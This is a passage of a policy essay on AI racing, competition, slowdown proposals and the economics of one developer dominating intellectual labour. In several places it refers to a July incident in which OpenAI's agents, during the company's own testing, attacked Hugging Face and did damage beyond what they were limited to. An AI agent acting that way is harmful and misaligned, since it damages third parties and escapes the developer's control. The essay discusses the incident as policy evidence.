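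That is a large difference in what a model will do for a malicious user, but it is little evidence of whether the developer could keep control of a much stronger model, and it was OpenAI's agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic also gains commercially from rules that hold back its Chinese competitors.

Their other reply is that the 25% in the top left corner isn't available. If B will race regardless, A's choice is between 40% and 31%, and it should race. This is a good answer for a side that has tried to get an agreement and failed. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that accounts like his help to create that situation, because treating AI as a contest for national survival makes the dangerous world he describes more likely.

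American officials are now negotiating with China while competing with it. In November the administration tightened its chip controls days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, and the two leaders still agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The agreement limits what the two countries may do with AI but leaves both free to develop it as fast as before.

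## The case for leaving competition alone

Other people regard competition as the safeguard. If several companies sell similar models, none of them can charge much more than its costs or decide alone what people may do with AI. Customers find faults that a developer's testers missed, and they switch to a rival's product when they can't trust the one they have. On this view, the main danger is a market with one or two developers and a government that protects them from everybody else.

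Whether five developers are safer than one depends on the kind of harm. If a faulty model harms only the people who use it, a bad update from one of five equal companies reaches a fifth of users instead of all of them. But one dangerous model is enough to cause a catastrophe. With the 3% chance per developer assumed earlier, having five developers instead of one raises the total risk from 3% to about 14.1%.

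People who favour competition answer that it also gives everyone else comparable models to defend themselves with. If those defenders contain a dangerous model four times out of five, each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the total for all five falls to about 3%, no more than for a single developer whose model nobody could match. If the defenders did worse, competition would carry a greater risk of catastrophe than a monopoly, though a monopoly has other dangers.

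### Who holds this view

The best-known version of the argument is *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay by Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Andreessen (2023) describes AI as "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology", and regards software that decides to kill people as fiction. He sorts those who want restrictions into Baptists and bootleggers, after the Baptists who sincerely thought drink was harmful and the bootleggers who profited from selling it illegally when America banned alcohol in the 1920s. In his view, AI companies that ask for regulation are bootleggers who want protection from start-ups and free models. He would let companies of every size build as fast as they can. He also wants the United States to beat China, so he partly agrees with those who want to get there first.

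His business partner, Ben Horowitz, worries more about a handful of developers coming to dominate. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), a podcast episode from July, he calls open-source models critical for security, innovation and competition. These are mostly open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. In an article, Andreessen Horowitz expects start-ups and researchers to build on such models because they are cheap and easy to modify.

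In November, Reuters reported that the Trump administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), David Friedberg, an investor who co-hosts the All-In podcast, objected that any group with the power to decide what software others may use becomes tyrannical, even if it doesn't intend to.

The economist Tyler Cowen is less excited than Andreessen about what AI will do soon. *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen, 2025) argues that much of the economy consists of inefficient, often government-subsidised sectors that will be slow to adopt AI. He expects no mass unemployment, but Fortune (2026) reports that he does expect most jobs to change, which will be hard on people psychologically and on institutions. He opposes nationalising AI because private companies built the strongest models, according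 to TBPN Digest's *How to lose the AI arms race* (2026). In The Free Press, he wrote that when a friend asked what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much". If he is right, attempts to slow AI will mostly fail, so he has less reason to worry that they will delay its benefits.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected an industry-wide slowdown three days after Amodei's September essay. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied a slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model itself. If companies already hold back products that aren't ready, they may not need a common rule. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives this argument some theoretical support. In its model, profit-seeking firms can slow down without government help if the danger to their own profits is high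 enough. But one delayed launch is weak evidence, and a company that delays a launch can keep training the model and using it internally.

### Whom the rules would protect

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, also warns that intervention could protect the established companies, but he doesn't share the others' optimism about the industry. Fudenberg and Koh cite him and Horowitz together for this warning. Horowitz thinks AI is enormously valuable and fears that a few companies will keep it to themselves, while Doctorow thinks the companies oversell it. The title of his 2026 book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*, uses his term for a worker who has become a machine's assistant. He has also campaigned for years for stronger antitrust enforcement, so he probably wouldn't support leaving the big companies alone.

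Rules can protect large companies because much of the cost of complying with them is fixed. A licence that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but it exceeds the entire revenue of a start-up that earns $20 million, which could not survive paying it. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) calls bad government policy the greatest threat to start-ups. In *Protect Open-Source AI From Attacks by Big Tech*, Ramaswamy, Andreessen Horowitz's chief legal officer, accuses the largest technology companies of shaping rules to extend their dominance. A government could exempt small developers, but a successful start-up would eventually outgrow the exemption.

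A leak showed that Anthropic had been circulating a draft AI bill in Congress, so at least one leading developer tries to write the rules. But thezvi, in *AI #191*, describes the draft as similar to the proposed FRONTIER Act but weaker. A company that wanted heavy regulation to crush its smaller rivals would have had reason to make the draft stronger. Weak rules might still suit Anthropic if they prevented strict ones.

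David Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that issue American driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aircraft manufacturing is one, though two companies make nearly all the world's large airliners. That is close to the outcome Horowitz fears, but the cost of developing an airliner probably explains more of this concentration than regulation does.

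Andreessen Horowitz has its own money at stake because it invests in AI companies, and Andreessen sits on Meta's board, according to Cisco's *Venture & AI*. The firm and its founders have given more than $115 million in the current American election cycle, more than any other openly declared donor, according to Spider's Web's *Nie rządzi żadną firmą, słucha się go Trump* (2026), which cites the New York Times for the figure. Spider's Web also cites a Bloomberg report in which a former official says the firm's chief lobbyist can in practice veto proposed AI rules. The White House denies this. If we discount Amodei's case for a slowdown because Anthropic might profit from it, we should discount Andreessen's case against one for the same reason.

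### What delay would cost

A slowdown would also delay research, economic growth and AI-assisted treatments, and some patients could die before the treatments reached them. Andreessen thinks regulation has already caused such delays. In The a16z Show's *Marc Andreessen* (2026), he says productivity grew three times as fast between 1880 and 1930 as it has since 1971, and he blames regulation for most of the decline. Some economists explain the decline differently. Robert Gordon, for example, thinks electricity and indoor plumbing changed life more than later inventions did.

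Even a short delay can have a lasting cost, because growth compounds. Suppose AI would add half a percentage point to annual growth, and a pause permanently loses one year of that extra growth. A $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, would produce about $150 billion less each year from then on.

How much AI will add to the economy is disputed. Amodei has predicted American growth of 10% to 15% a year. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) replies that manufacturing, law and banking make up only about 20% of the American economy, so doubling their productivity would raise total output by 20%. Growth at Amodei's rate would exceed that one-time gain within two years. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, points out that the money and talent now going into AI would be put to other uses during a pause. A fair estimate of the cost of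 delay therefore subtracts what they would produce elsewhere.

The better case for leaving competition alone is medical. Even The Korea Times' columnist, who thinks the promised boom is an illusion, allows that AI could bring major medical breakthroughs. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay means 6 million more deaths. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill 8 billion people, so a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of such a catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points.

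Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who puts that chance above 10%, should accept a year's delay if it would remove a hundredth of the danger. Andreessen, who thinks there is no such danger, should refuse. Someone in between might also refuse if they expected less careful developers to continue during the pause. The two sides could agree on every figure for medicine and growth and still disagree about delay, because they disagree about how large the risk is and whether waiting reduces it.

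Cowen challenges people on Hubinger's side to name investments that would pay off if they are right. Yglesias answers that their advice to him was mostly bullish, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it has paid off well. That advice is consistent with their fears, since they expect AI to become very powerful before it goes wrong, and no bet on human extinction could pay out to anyone.

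### What release teaches

Defenders of competition also argue that people learn more about a technology by using it than by waiting. An essay from CIRSD, a foreign-policy think tank, quotes Cowen's response to the 2023 call for a six-month pause. He asked what would have happened if the world had suspended work on social media for six months in 2006. The harms were hardly obvious then, so he doubted that anyone would have learned much about them.

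Public release can expose rare faults much sooner than private testing. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, a hundred testers each holding a hundred conversations a day would need about a hundred days, on average, to see it once. Ten million customers each holding one conversation a day would run into it about ten times on the first day. If a developer releases models in small steps, customers find such faults while the models are still too weak to do much damage, and the developer can correct them before the next step. A company that worked in secret for three years and then released everything at once would discover these faults all together, in a far stronger model.

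Cowen's example also counts partly against his argument. He wrote that the effects of social media are still contested, so some 17 years of use by billions of people had not settled the matter either. Use reveals a fault quickly when the user can see it, as when an assistant invents a court case, but slow changes in society are much harder to trace to a product. And if a fault causes a catastrophe the first time it occurs, there is no chance to correct it.

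Gradual release also requires developers to release what they have. Competition for customers encourages that, but a developer that hopes to win by automating AI research has reason to keep its best model to itself. At least one of the models behind July's attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, so customers had no chance to find its faults. Outside researchers can examine open-weight models far more closely than closed ones, which helps to find faults, but the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

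### Whether customers pay for safety

The claim that the market rewards safe products holds up well when the fault harms the buyer. If an accounting assistant has a 1% chance each year of wrecking a firm's records, and repairing them would cost $500,000, the firm should pay up to $5,000 a year more for an assistant without that risk. Developers can earn that money by making their models more reliable, even if no regulator requires it.

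Buyers need to know which assistant is safer. Independent tests and published safety reports would help, so people who believe in markets have good reason to want more disclosure. Friedberg nevertheless objects to labelling open models at all. The label under discussion at the time was about whether a model was Chinese, and a customer could learn little from that about whether the model would damage her accounts.

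Customers have less reason to pay for protection against rare harms that fall on everyone. Suppose a safer model would lower the yearly chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in ten thousand. That is worth $1 billion a year to the world, but only about 12 cents to the average person. A customer who cared only about her own losses would pay no more than that, even if her purchase alone decided which model the developer built. If the safer model cost a dollar more, she and every customer like her would buy the other one.

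People who favour competition reply that the law, as well as customers, can punish a careless developer. Friedberg wants the law to penalise what people do with software, because he thinks limits on the software itself create "a regulated monopoly" for the companies that sell closed models. This works best when a person misuses a model and the police can find him. There was no such person in the Hugging Face attack, so the law would have to hold OpenAI responsible.

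Holding developers liable can discourage much of the harm that customers ignore. If a company must pay for the damage its models do to strangers, it will spend to prevent that damage whether or not its customers care. But neither a company nor its insurer can pay out more than it is worth, and after the worst catastrophes there would be no courts to award damages.

A better version of the reply is that small and large harms often have the same causes. A model that ignores instructions may delete a customer's files today and do something much worse once it is more capable. If lawsuits and lost sales force developers to correct that tendency now, they also reduce the larger risk. This would work if developers corrected the cause, but a cheaper fix that only stopped the model from deleting files would satisfy the customer and the court equally well. Some dangerous tendencies may also not appear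 until models are stronger.

Reputation disciplines companies more widely than the courts do, because a company can lose public trust over an accident that caused little damage. But the public may blame the whole industry, so that careful companies share the loss with the careless one. American nuclear utilities learned this from the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. That year they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, since a serious accident at any of them could have turned the public against them all. AI developers have the same reason to watch one another, though a similar institute would be a step towards the common rules that Andreessen and Zuckerberg think unnecessary.

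## The case that there is no race to AGI

Amodei and Andreessen disagree about whether AI companies should slow down, but both think the companies are heading for something enormous. Others doubt that AI development has such an endpoint. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did, without any company or country winning by reaching a particular point first. They also note that talking about a race helps many of those who do it to raise money or avoid regulation.

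Computer scientists, critics of the technology industry and people who study Chinese policy have each concluded, for different reasons, that there is no race to AGI. A reader could accept one group's reasons and reject the others'.

### Why arriving first may not matter

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a technology, building products with it, and diffusion, the process by which a society comes to use it. They think each stage has its own speed limit and that the economic gains come only with diffusion. They count even major technologies such as electricity as "normal".

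Electricity shows why a new technology can take decades to produce large gains. Factory owners first replaced their steam engines with electric motors and gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after they had rearranged whole factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect offices to go through something similar. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

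Programming, where AI has advanced fastest, has the same problem. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) estimates that coding and debugging were only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If the rest took as long as before, an engineer would get through only 1.5 times as much work even if AI did the coding and debugging instantly.

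In *AGI is not a milestone*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The bomb's builders could see that they had succeeded, and it affected the war at once. A company that announced AGI tomorrow could not demonstrate success so clearly, because whether a machine outperforms people at most paid work depends partly on what employers and regulators let it do. Hospitals and law firms would also have to reorganise around it, and if that takes decades, a lead of a few months is worth little.

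Kapoor and Narayanan draw on Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that countries rise by spreading new technologies widely through their economies, and disputes the usual view that they rise by dominating the newest industries. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, but the United States overtook its rivals because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers and spread machine tools across many industries. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, which put computers to wider use. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan thought the same reasoning favoured America over China, which lagged in cloud computing, digitisation and workforce training.

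The American economy has so far behaved as they would expect. The journalist Derek Thompson, who disagrees with them about AI's dangers, accepted in 2026 that growth was average and unemployment below 5%. But those figures would not surprise people who expect AGI in 2028 either.

A better objection is that AI might help to spread itself, which the technologies Ding studied could not do. An AI system that could do an engineer's work might help a company reorganise, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign a factory. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits. Narayanan replies that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology. For example, a new medicine may need clinical trials lasting 10 to 15 years, however quickly an AI system designs it.

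His reply works for medicine, but it doesn't obviously work for war. Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead is mainly military, and Kapoor and Narayanan say they leave military AI out of their analysis. An army can adopt a better weapon even if civilian businesses such as law firms are slow to change how they work.

The blogger Scott Alexander, one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main critics, accepts that there would be no race if AI were a technology like electricity. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he writes that Thomas Edison perhaps won the race for electricity, but Edison's descendants don't rule the world, and every developed country has electricity. Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI is that sort of technology.

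### Who gains from talk of AGI

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because a benefit with no stated limit can be used to justify any harm or expense. Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed worries about data centre emissions by arguing that people were failing to solve climate change anyway and that AGI had the best chance of solving it. AGI also gives governments a reason to do nothing, because if one company doesn't build it, another supposedly will.

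The institute argues that the promise of AGI keeps investors paying for ever more computing power. It relies on a 2024 report by the journalist Brian Merchant, who found that companies such as OpenAI had made AGI "central to their marketing efforts". A company whose products don't yet cover their development costs can ask investors to wait for AGI. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits.

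Merchant's argument fitted 2024 better than it fits 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic now sell a great deal of AI to businesses, so they no longer have to rely on the promise of AGI in place of a product. But the valuation Anthropic hopes for in its share offering still depends heavily on what investors expect its models to do later.

Talk of a race with China has also been useful to companies that want fewer rules. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* says that industry has used it since the mid-2010s, including to oppose a federal data-protection law and a package of antitrust reforms. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) gives newer examples. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style regulation. The leader of a technology trade group used the race to defend a proposed ten-year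 ban on state AI laws.

These examples are a good reason to distrust lobbyists who mention China, but they don't settle whether there is a race, since people can use a true claim for selfish ends. The institute's independent evidence that AGI is far off comes mainly from a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in early 2025, in which 76% thought scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce it. The survey predates the advances of 2026, and companies can race to build AGI even if none of them ever succeeds.

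The institute's account may even help explain why the companies hurry. A company that raises money by promising AGI spends it on chips and researchers, and its investors expect quick results. The company can therefore end up working faster because of a promise that began as marketing.

### What China says it wants

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence. China's national plans are mostly about using AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to put AI into research, industry, consumer products and public services. Its targets are for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The plan sets no target date for AGI.

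Other Chinese statements are harder to reconcile with this view. In April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. DeepSeek says its aim is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that pursuing AGI was his company's first goal. Beijing could change its plans if it came to believe that AGI would decide which country was stronger.

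The published evidence suggests that the Chinese government puts applying AI first, while some Chinese companies want to build AGI as well. This weakens the national case for the United States to build AGI first, which assumes that China would pursue AGI at full speed whatever the United States did. The evidence about China does not show whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are racing one another.

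### How belief in a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of a race is dangerous in itself, apart from the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it. A government that thinks it is behind may neglect safety and stop cooperating with its supposed rival, even if the rival is not racing.

The coordination game described earlier shows how this can happen. A developer should pace only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to pace. Suppose it paces because it puts that chance at 60%. If alarming speeches lower its estimate to 40%, it races instead. The rival sees this and has good reason to race too. Both then race even though neither's interests have changed, and both can say they were right to worry.

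In a prisoner's dilemma, the speeches would make no difference, because both sides would race no matter what they believed about each other. So Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning matters most if the developers or governments would prefer mutual restraint to winning.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson describe the same process between countries as a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive measures look like a threat to the other. They add that a sprint can speed up the pursuer directly. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but competitors learned from the release that the approach worked at scale. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later.

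### Whether automated AI research is a finish line

For people who find AGI too vague a goal, Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, recommends naming the specific milestone that is supposed to change everything, such as the full automation of AI research and development. A developer that reached it might improve its models so quickly that nobody could catch up, in which case being first would matter a great deal.

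That milestone looks closer than it did when Narayanan and Kapoor published their essay. In May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote of his "reluctant view" that AI research will be automated from end to end (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 455*). The same month, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that design cycles were getting shorter, though people were still involved. Amodei said in September that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

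Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their emphasis in response. They wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it. By July 2026, Narayanan was asking his audience to suppose it happened within a year, and arguing that the consequences would be smaller than people expect.

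He pointed out that "recursive self-improvement" could mean a program that tries thousands of small adjustments and keeps the ones that work, which is nothing new. It could also mean replacing the creativity of the world's AI researchers. He expects AI to improve fastest at things a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and much more slowly at creative research. In his group's measurements, AI agents' accuracy rose sharply over about two years, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

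His group also gives agents research problems that human teams have worked on but not yet published, so that the agents can't look up the answers and the human researchers can judge the results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an August essay that Narayanan and Kapoor list in *At a glance*, presents early evidence from two case studies. Two cases are a small sample, and agents could soon be able to do this research if they keep improving at the present rate.

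Even if Narayanan is right about creativity, a model could become dangerous by improving only at things a computer can check, such as breaking into other computers. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids defend themselves, because they think restricting access to the best models would gain a few months at most.

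The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor because it took place during OpenAI's own testing. In their framework, AI does good and harm when people deploy it, so the speed of development matters much less. They could answer that the agents did damage because OpenAI had failed to limit what the agents could reach, and that people can choose how much power to give a capable system. But in this case a developer made that choice, and developers in a hurry may choose badly.

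### Hurrying without a finish line

Companies could be rushing to build AGI even if it has no clear threshold. Two shops can undercut each other for years without either winning anything final. Under the definition in the first step of the argument, developers are racing if they go faster than they would choose to without their rivals.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 458*, writes that slowing AI down to gain time would probably be good if it could be done well, but that without a coordinated global slowdown, AI development continues at breakneck speed. Narayanan told his audience that many companies say they are racing towards recursive self-improvement and that he takes them seriously, but he rejects the idea that a country can win by reaching AGI first. Cowen (2026), in *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, likewise told staff at Google DeepMind that he expects very powerful AI but sees "a continuum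 rather than a discrete point".

The lack of a threshold matters more to the second step of the argument, which concerns the prize. If there is no point at which the winner takes everything, a developer that arrives six months late loses some customers and can win them back. It has much less reason to skip a safety test than one that expects a rival to take the whole world economy. But companies that wrongly believe the winner will take everything can hurry just as much as if they were right.

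Despite their title, Arbel and Tokson worry most about how racing affects safety. They think no one can win the race, but that trying to win makes developers careless. They want common safety standards, international agreements on military AI and "measured pacing of frontier development", which is close to what Amodei proposed four months later.

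## Could one developer come to own intellectual labour?

Arbel and Tokson think nobody can win the race, while Harris says the competitors believe the winner could own the world economy. A winner's gains would depend on how much the world pays for intellectual work and what share of that money one company could keep.

### The size of the prize

World GDP was $118 trillion last year, according to the World Bank figure in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026). Roadblock Radio puts labour's share of GDP at 52.6% in 2025, down from 53.0% in 2015, so the world's workers earned roughly $62 trillion. The UN Statistics Division's *Reduced inequalities* also reports the fall but gives no figure. Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) explains that the share includes employers' social contributions and self-employed people's earnings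 from their own work. It therefore covers a lawyer with her own practice.

Small changes in workers' share of global income amount to large sums of money. The International Labour Organization (ILO), a UN agency, estimated in 2024 that a fall of 1.6 percentage points since 2004 was costing workers $2.4 trillion a year, according to Gulf News' *Workers see dramatic fall in share of global income* (2024).

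It is harder to say how much of the $62 trillion goes to people who work mainly with their minds. In its prospectus, Anthropic puts it at more than $40 trillion, nearly two-thirds. If a third of the world's workers did such work, they would have to earn on average about 3.6 times as much as everyone else to reach that total. That is possible, because rich countries have most of the well-paid office jobs. If they earned only twice as much, the total would be $31 trillion. In the summer, Anthropic put its market at only $30 trillion, according to the title of Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth 30 trillion* (2026). A fair guess is therefore $30 trillion to $40 trillion a year.

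The leading developers earn very little by comparison. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $16.3 billion came in the first half, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). That leaves about $16.9 billion for the third quarter, or about $68 billion a year at the same rate. Both reported totals come from Anthropic's own filings.

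OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures are less certain. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in a November interview that annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, was close to $50 billion at the end of September. *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, quotes unnamed people who said it was still about $50 billion at the end of November.

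Reports in September had put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion, also citing unnamed sources. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) says investors had applied the 70% growth OpenAI told them about to an estimate of $40 billion for August. But Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) says a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships, to make it comparable with Anthropic's. If that is right, the gap between the two companies is smaller than $68 billion and $50 billion suggest.

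Together they earn about $118 billion a year, or 0.3% of the $40 trillion the world pays for intellectual work. Their revenue would have to double more than eight times to match that total. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was thirteen times what it had been a year earlier, so a few more doublings are easy to imagine, but OpenAI's sales seem to have been flat for two months.

### Four conditions for ownership

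For one developer to own intellectual labour, four things would have to be true:

1. AI replaces workers and does not merely assist them.
2. The leading developer stays ahead.
3. Competition does not push prices down to cost.
4. Law and politics let the developer keep the income.

If each had an even chance and none affected the others, the chance of all four would be about 6%. But they do affect one another. A company with a large and growing lead would find it easier to keep its prices up, and one that put millions of people out of work would find politicians less friendly.

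### Whether AI replaces workers

Alex Brunicki of the investment firm Backed VC told Fortune that Claude arguably does programmers' work from end to end, so the market for such a product is "essentially the labor market for that work output". But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise output per worker by 1.4% and total output by 0.8% over the next three years, which implies a fall in employment of about 0.6%.

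Anthropic has probably automated as much of its own work as almost any company. In September, Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to its code, Mint reports. Yet Anthropic's workforce must have more than doubled in a year, because revenue grew about thirteenfold while revenue per employee rose less than fivefold, from $1.4 million to $6.6 million. A firm growing that fast can automate much of a job and still hire more people to do the rest. Most of its customers are growing more slowly, so the same tools could lead them to employ fewer people.

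Economists disagree about how far replacement will go. Daron Acemoglu, who expects small effects, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% in total over ten years. He assumed that about a fifth of work tasks are exposed to AI and that employers would find it worth automating 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. He expected AI to cut the labour cost of those tasks by about 27%, and therefore their total cost by about 14%. Multiplying that 14% saving by the 4.6% share of tasks gives roughly 0.66%.

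AI has improved a great deal since he chose those numbers. If employers handed 20% of tasks to AI, the same calculation would give a gain of about 2.9%. If AI also cut the labour cost of those tasks by 95%, the gain would be about 10%. Most of the disagreement between Acemoglu and people who expect a transformed economy is about the share of tasks AI takes over and how much it saves on each, rather than his method.

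In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how wages change on the way to AGI. They treat work as a collection of tasks that machines take over one by one, starting with the simplest. Automation lowers wages by making workers compete for fewer tasks, while investment raises them because more machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks too complex for machines. If machines can eventually do everything, wages collapse, and they may start falling before then if automation outpaces investment.

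In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo argues that after full automation, wages end up close to the cost of the computing that could do the same work, and labour's share of GDP tends towards zero. A falling share does not have to make workers poorer. If the economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 52.6% to 10%, workers' total income would nearly double. But in Restrepo's model, the share that workers lose goes to the owners of computers. The owner could be a developer, but could equally be the companies that rent computers to the developer, or millions of shareholders. So mass replacement of workers would not by itself direct that income to any one company.

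### Whether a lead lasts

Leads in AI have recently been short. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for as long, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to the end of June 2026, and that a typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Epoch AI seems to count models rather than companies, so some of those changes may be a developer replacing its own model. Epoch AI warns that developers can optimise for particular tests.

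The economist Brad DeLong, in *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, concludes that if the best model's advantage over other models has really shrunk from 26% to 6%, the market is no longer winner-take-all. He may be right, but a small difference in test scores can matter a lot to a customer. An accounting firm might pay much more for a model that makes one serious mistake a year than for one that makes three.

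Customers do seem to move quickly to better products. Storyboard18's *OpenAI revenue tops $20 billion as computing capacity triples* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic's revenue for that whole year was $4.6 billion, but by the end of July 2026 its annualised revenue was $65 billion. OpenAI's sales then surged after it released GPT-6 in September, and stalled after GPT-6.2, which users liked less. If a lead in sales can disappear within a year, a developer has good reason to hurry but is unlikely to keep what it wins. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) also said that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", though its reason for doubting a winner-take-all market was that big investors would spread their money across all the companies.

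Followers also have an easier job than leaders. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient. Under one, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third of the previous year's amount, and under the other it falls to a tenth. A model that took $1 billion of computing to train would therefore take between $100 million and $330 million a year later, even if chips got no cheaper. Followers have to learn the better methods first, but they can do so from published papers and from researchers who change jobs. They can also train their models on the answers that the leader's model gives. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service, and Mint says these probably include rival laboratories training on its models' answers.

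In October 2025, Epoch estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. That lag gives a closed model's owner little time to sell an ability that nobody else offers. But the estimate is based on tests, and open-weight models may do better on tests than at customers' actual work.

Computing costs favour the companies already in front. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion by the end of the decade. Very few companies could match this. But Meta hopes to raise up to $95 billion by selling shares, Google planned in June to raise $80 billion for AI, and SpaceX has a $40 billion deal to lease chips and servers. Spending on this scale can keep start-ups out and still leave four or five giants, none of which can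 easily outspend the others.

A developer can also keep its best model off the market, so public rankings could understate its lead. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2, but offers Mythos 5.2, a variant of the same underlying model, only to vetted organisations for cybersecurity and biomedical research. A withheld model earns less, but rivals can't train on its answers, and its developer can still use it. A developer may also withhold a model because it isn't safe, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. In that case, it may lose sales and still consider the model too risky to use itself.

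### AI that speeds up its maker's research

The best reason to expect a lasting lead is that AI could do much of the research that produces better AI. Suppose a rival is always six months behind the leader. If both companies improve their models by 10% a month, the leader's models are about 1.8 times as good as the rival's. If automated research raises the pace to 50% a month, they are about 11 times as good once both companies are improving at that rate. A delay that now loses a developer some customers could then leave it without a product worth buying.

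Both leading companies have published measures of how much their models help. Anthropic says its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It had earlier reported an eightfold increase up to the second quarter, measured in lines merged into its code. Either the work sped up sharply over the summer or the two figures count different things. The amount of code is also a poor measure of progress, because a model may write fifty lines where a person would have written five.

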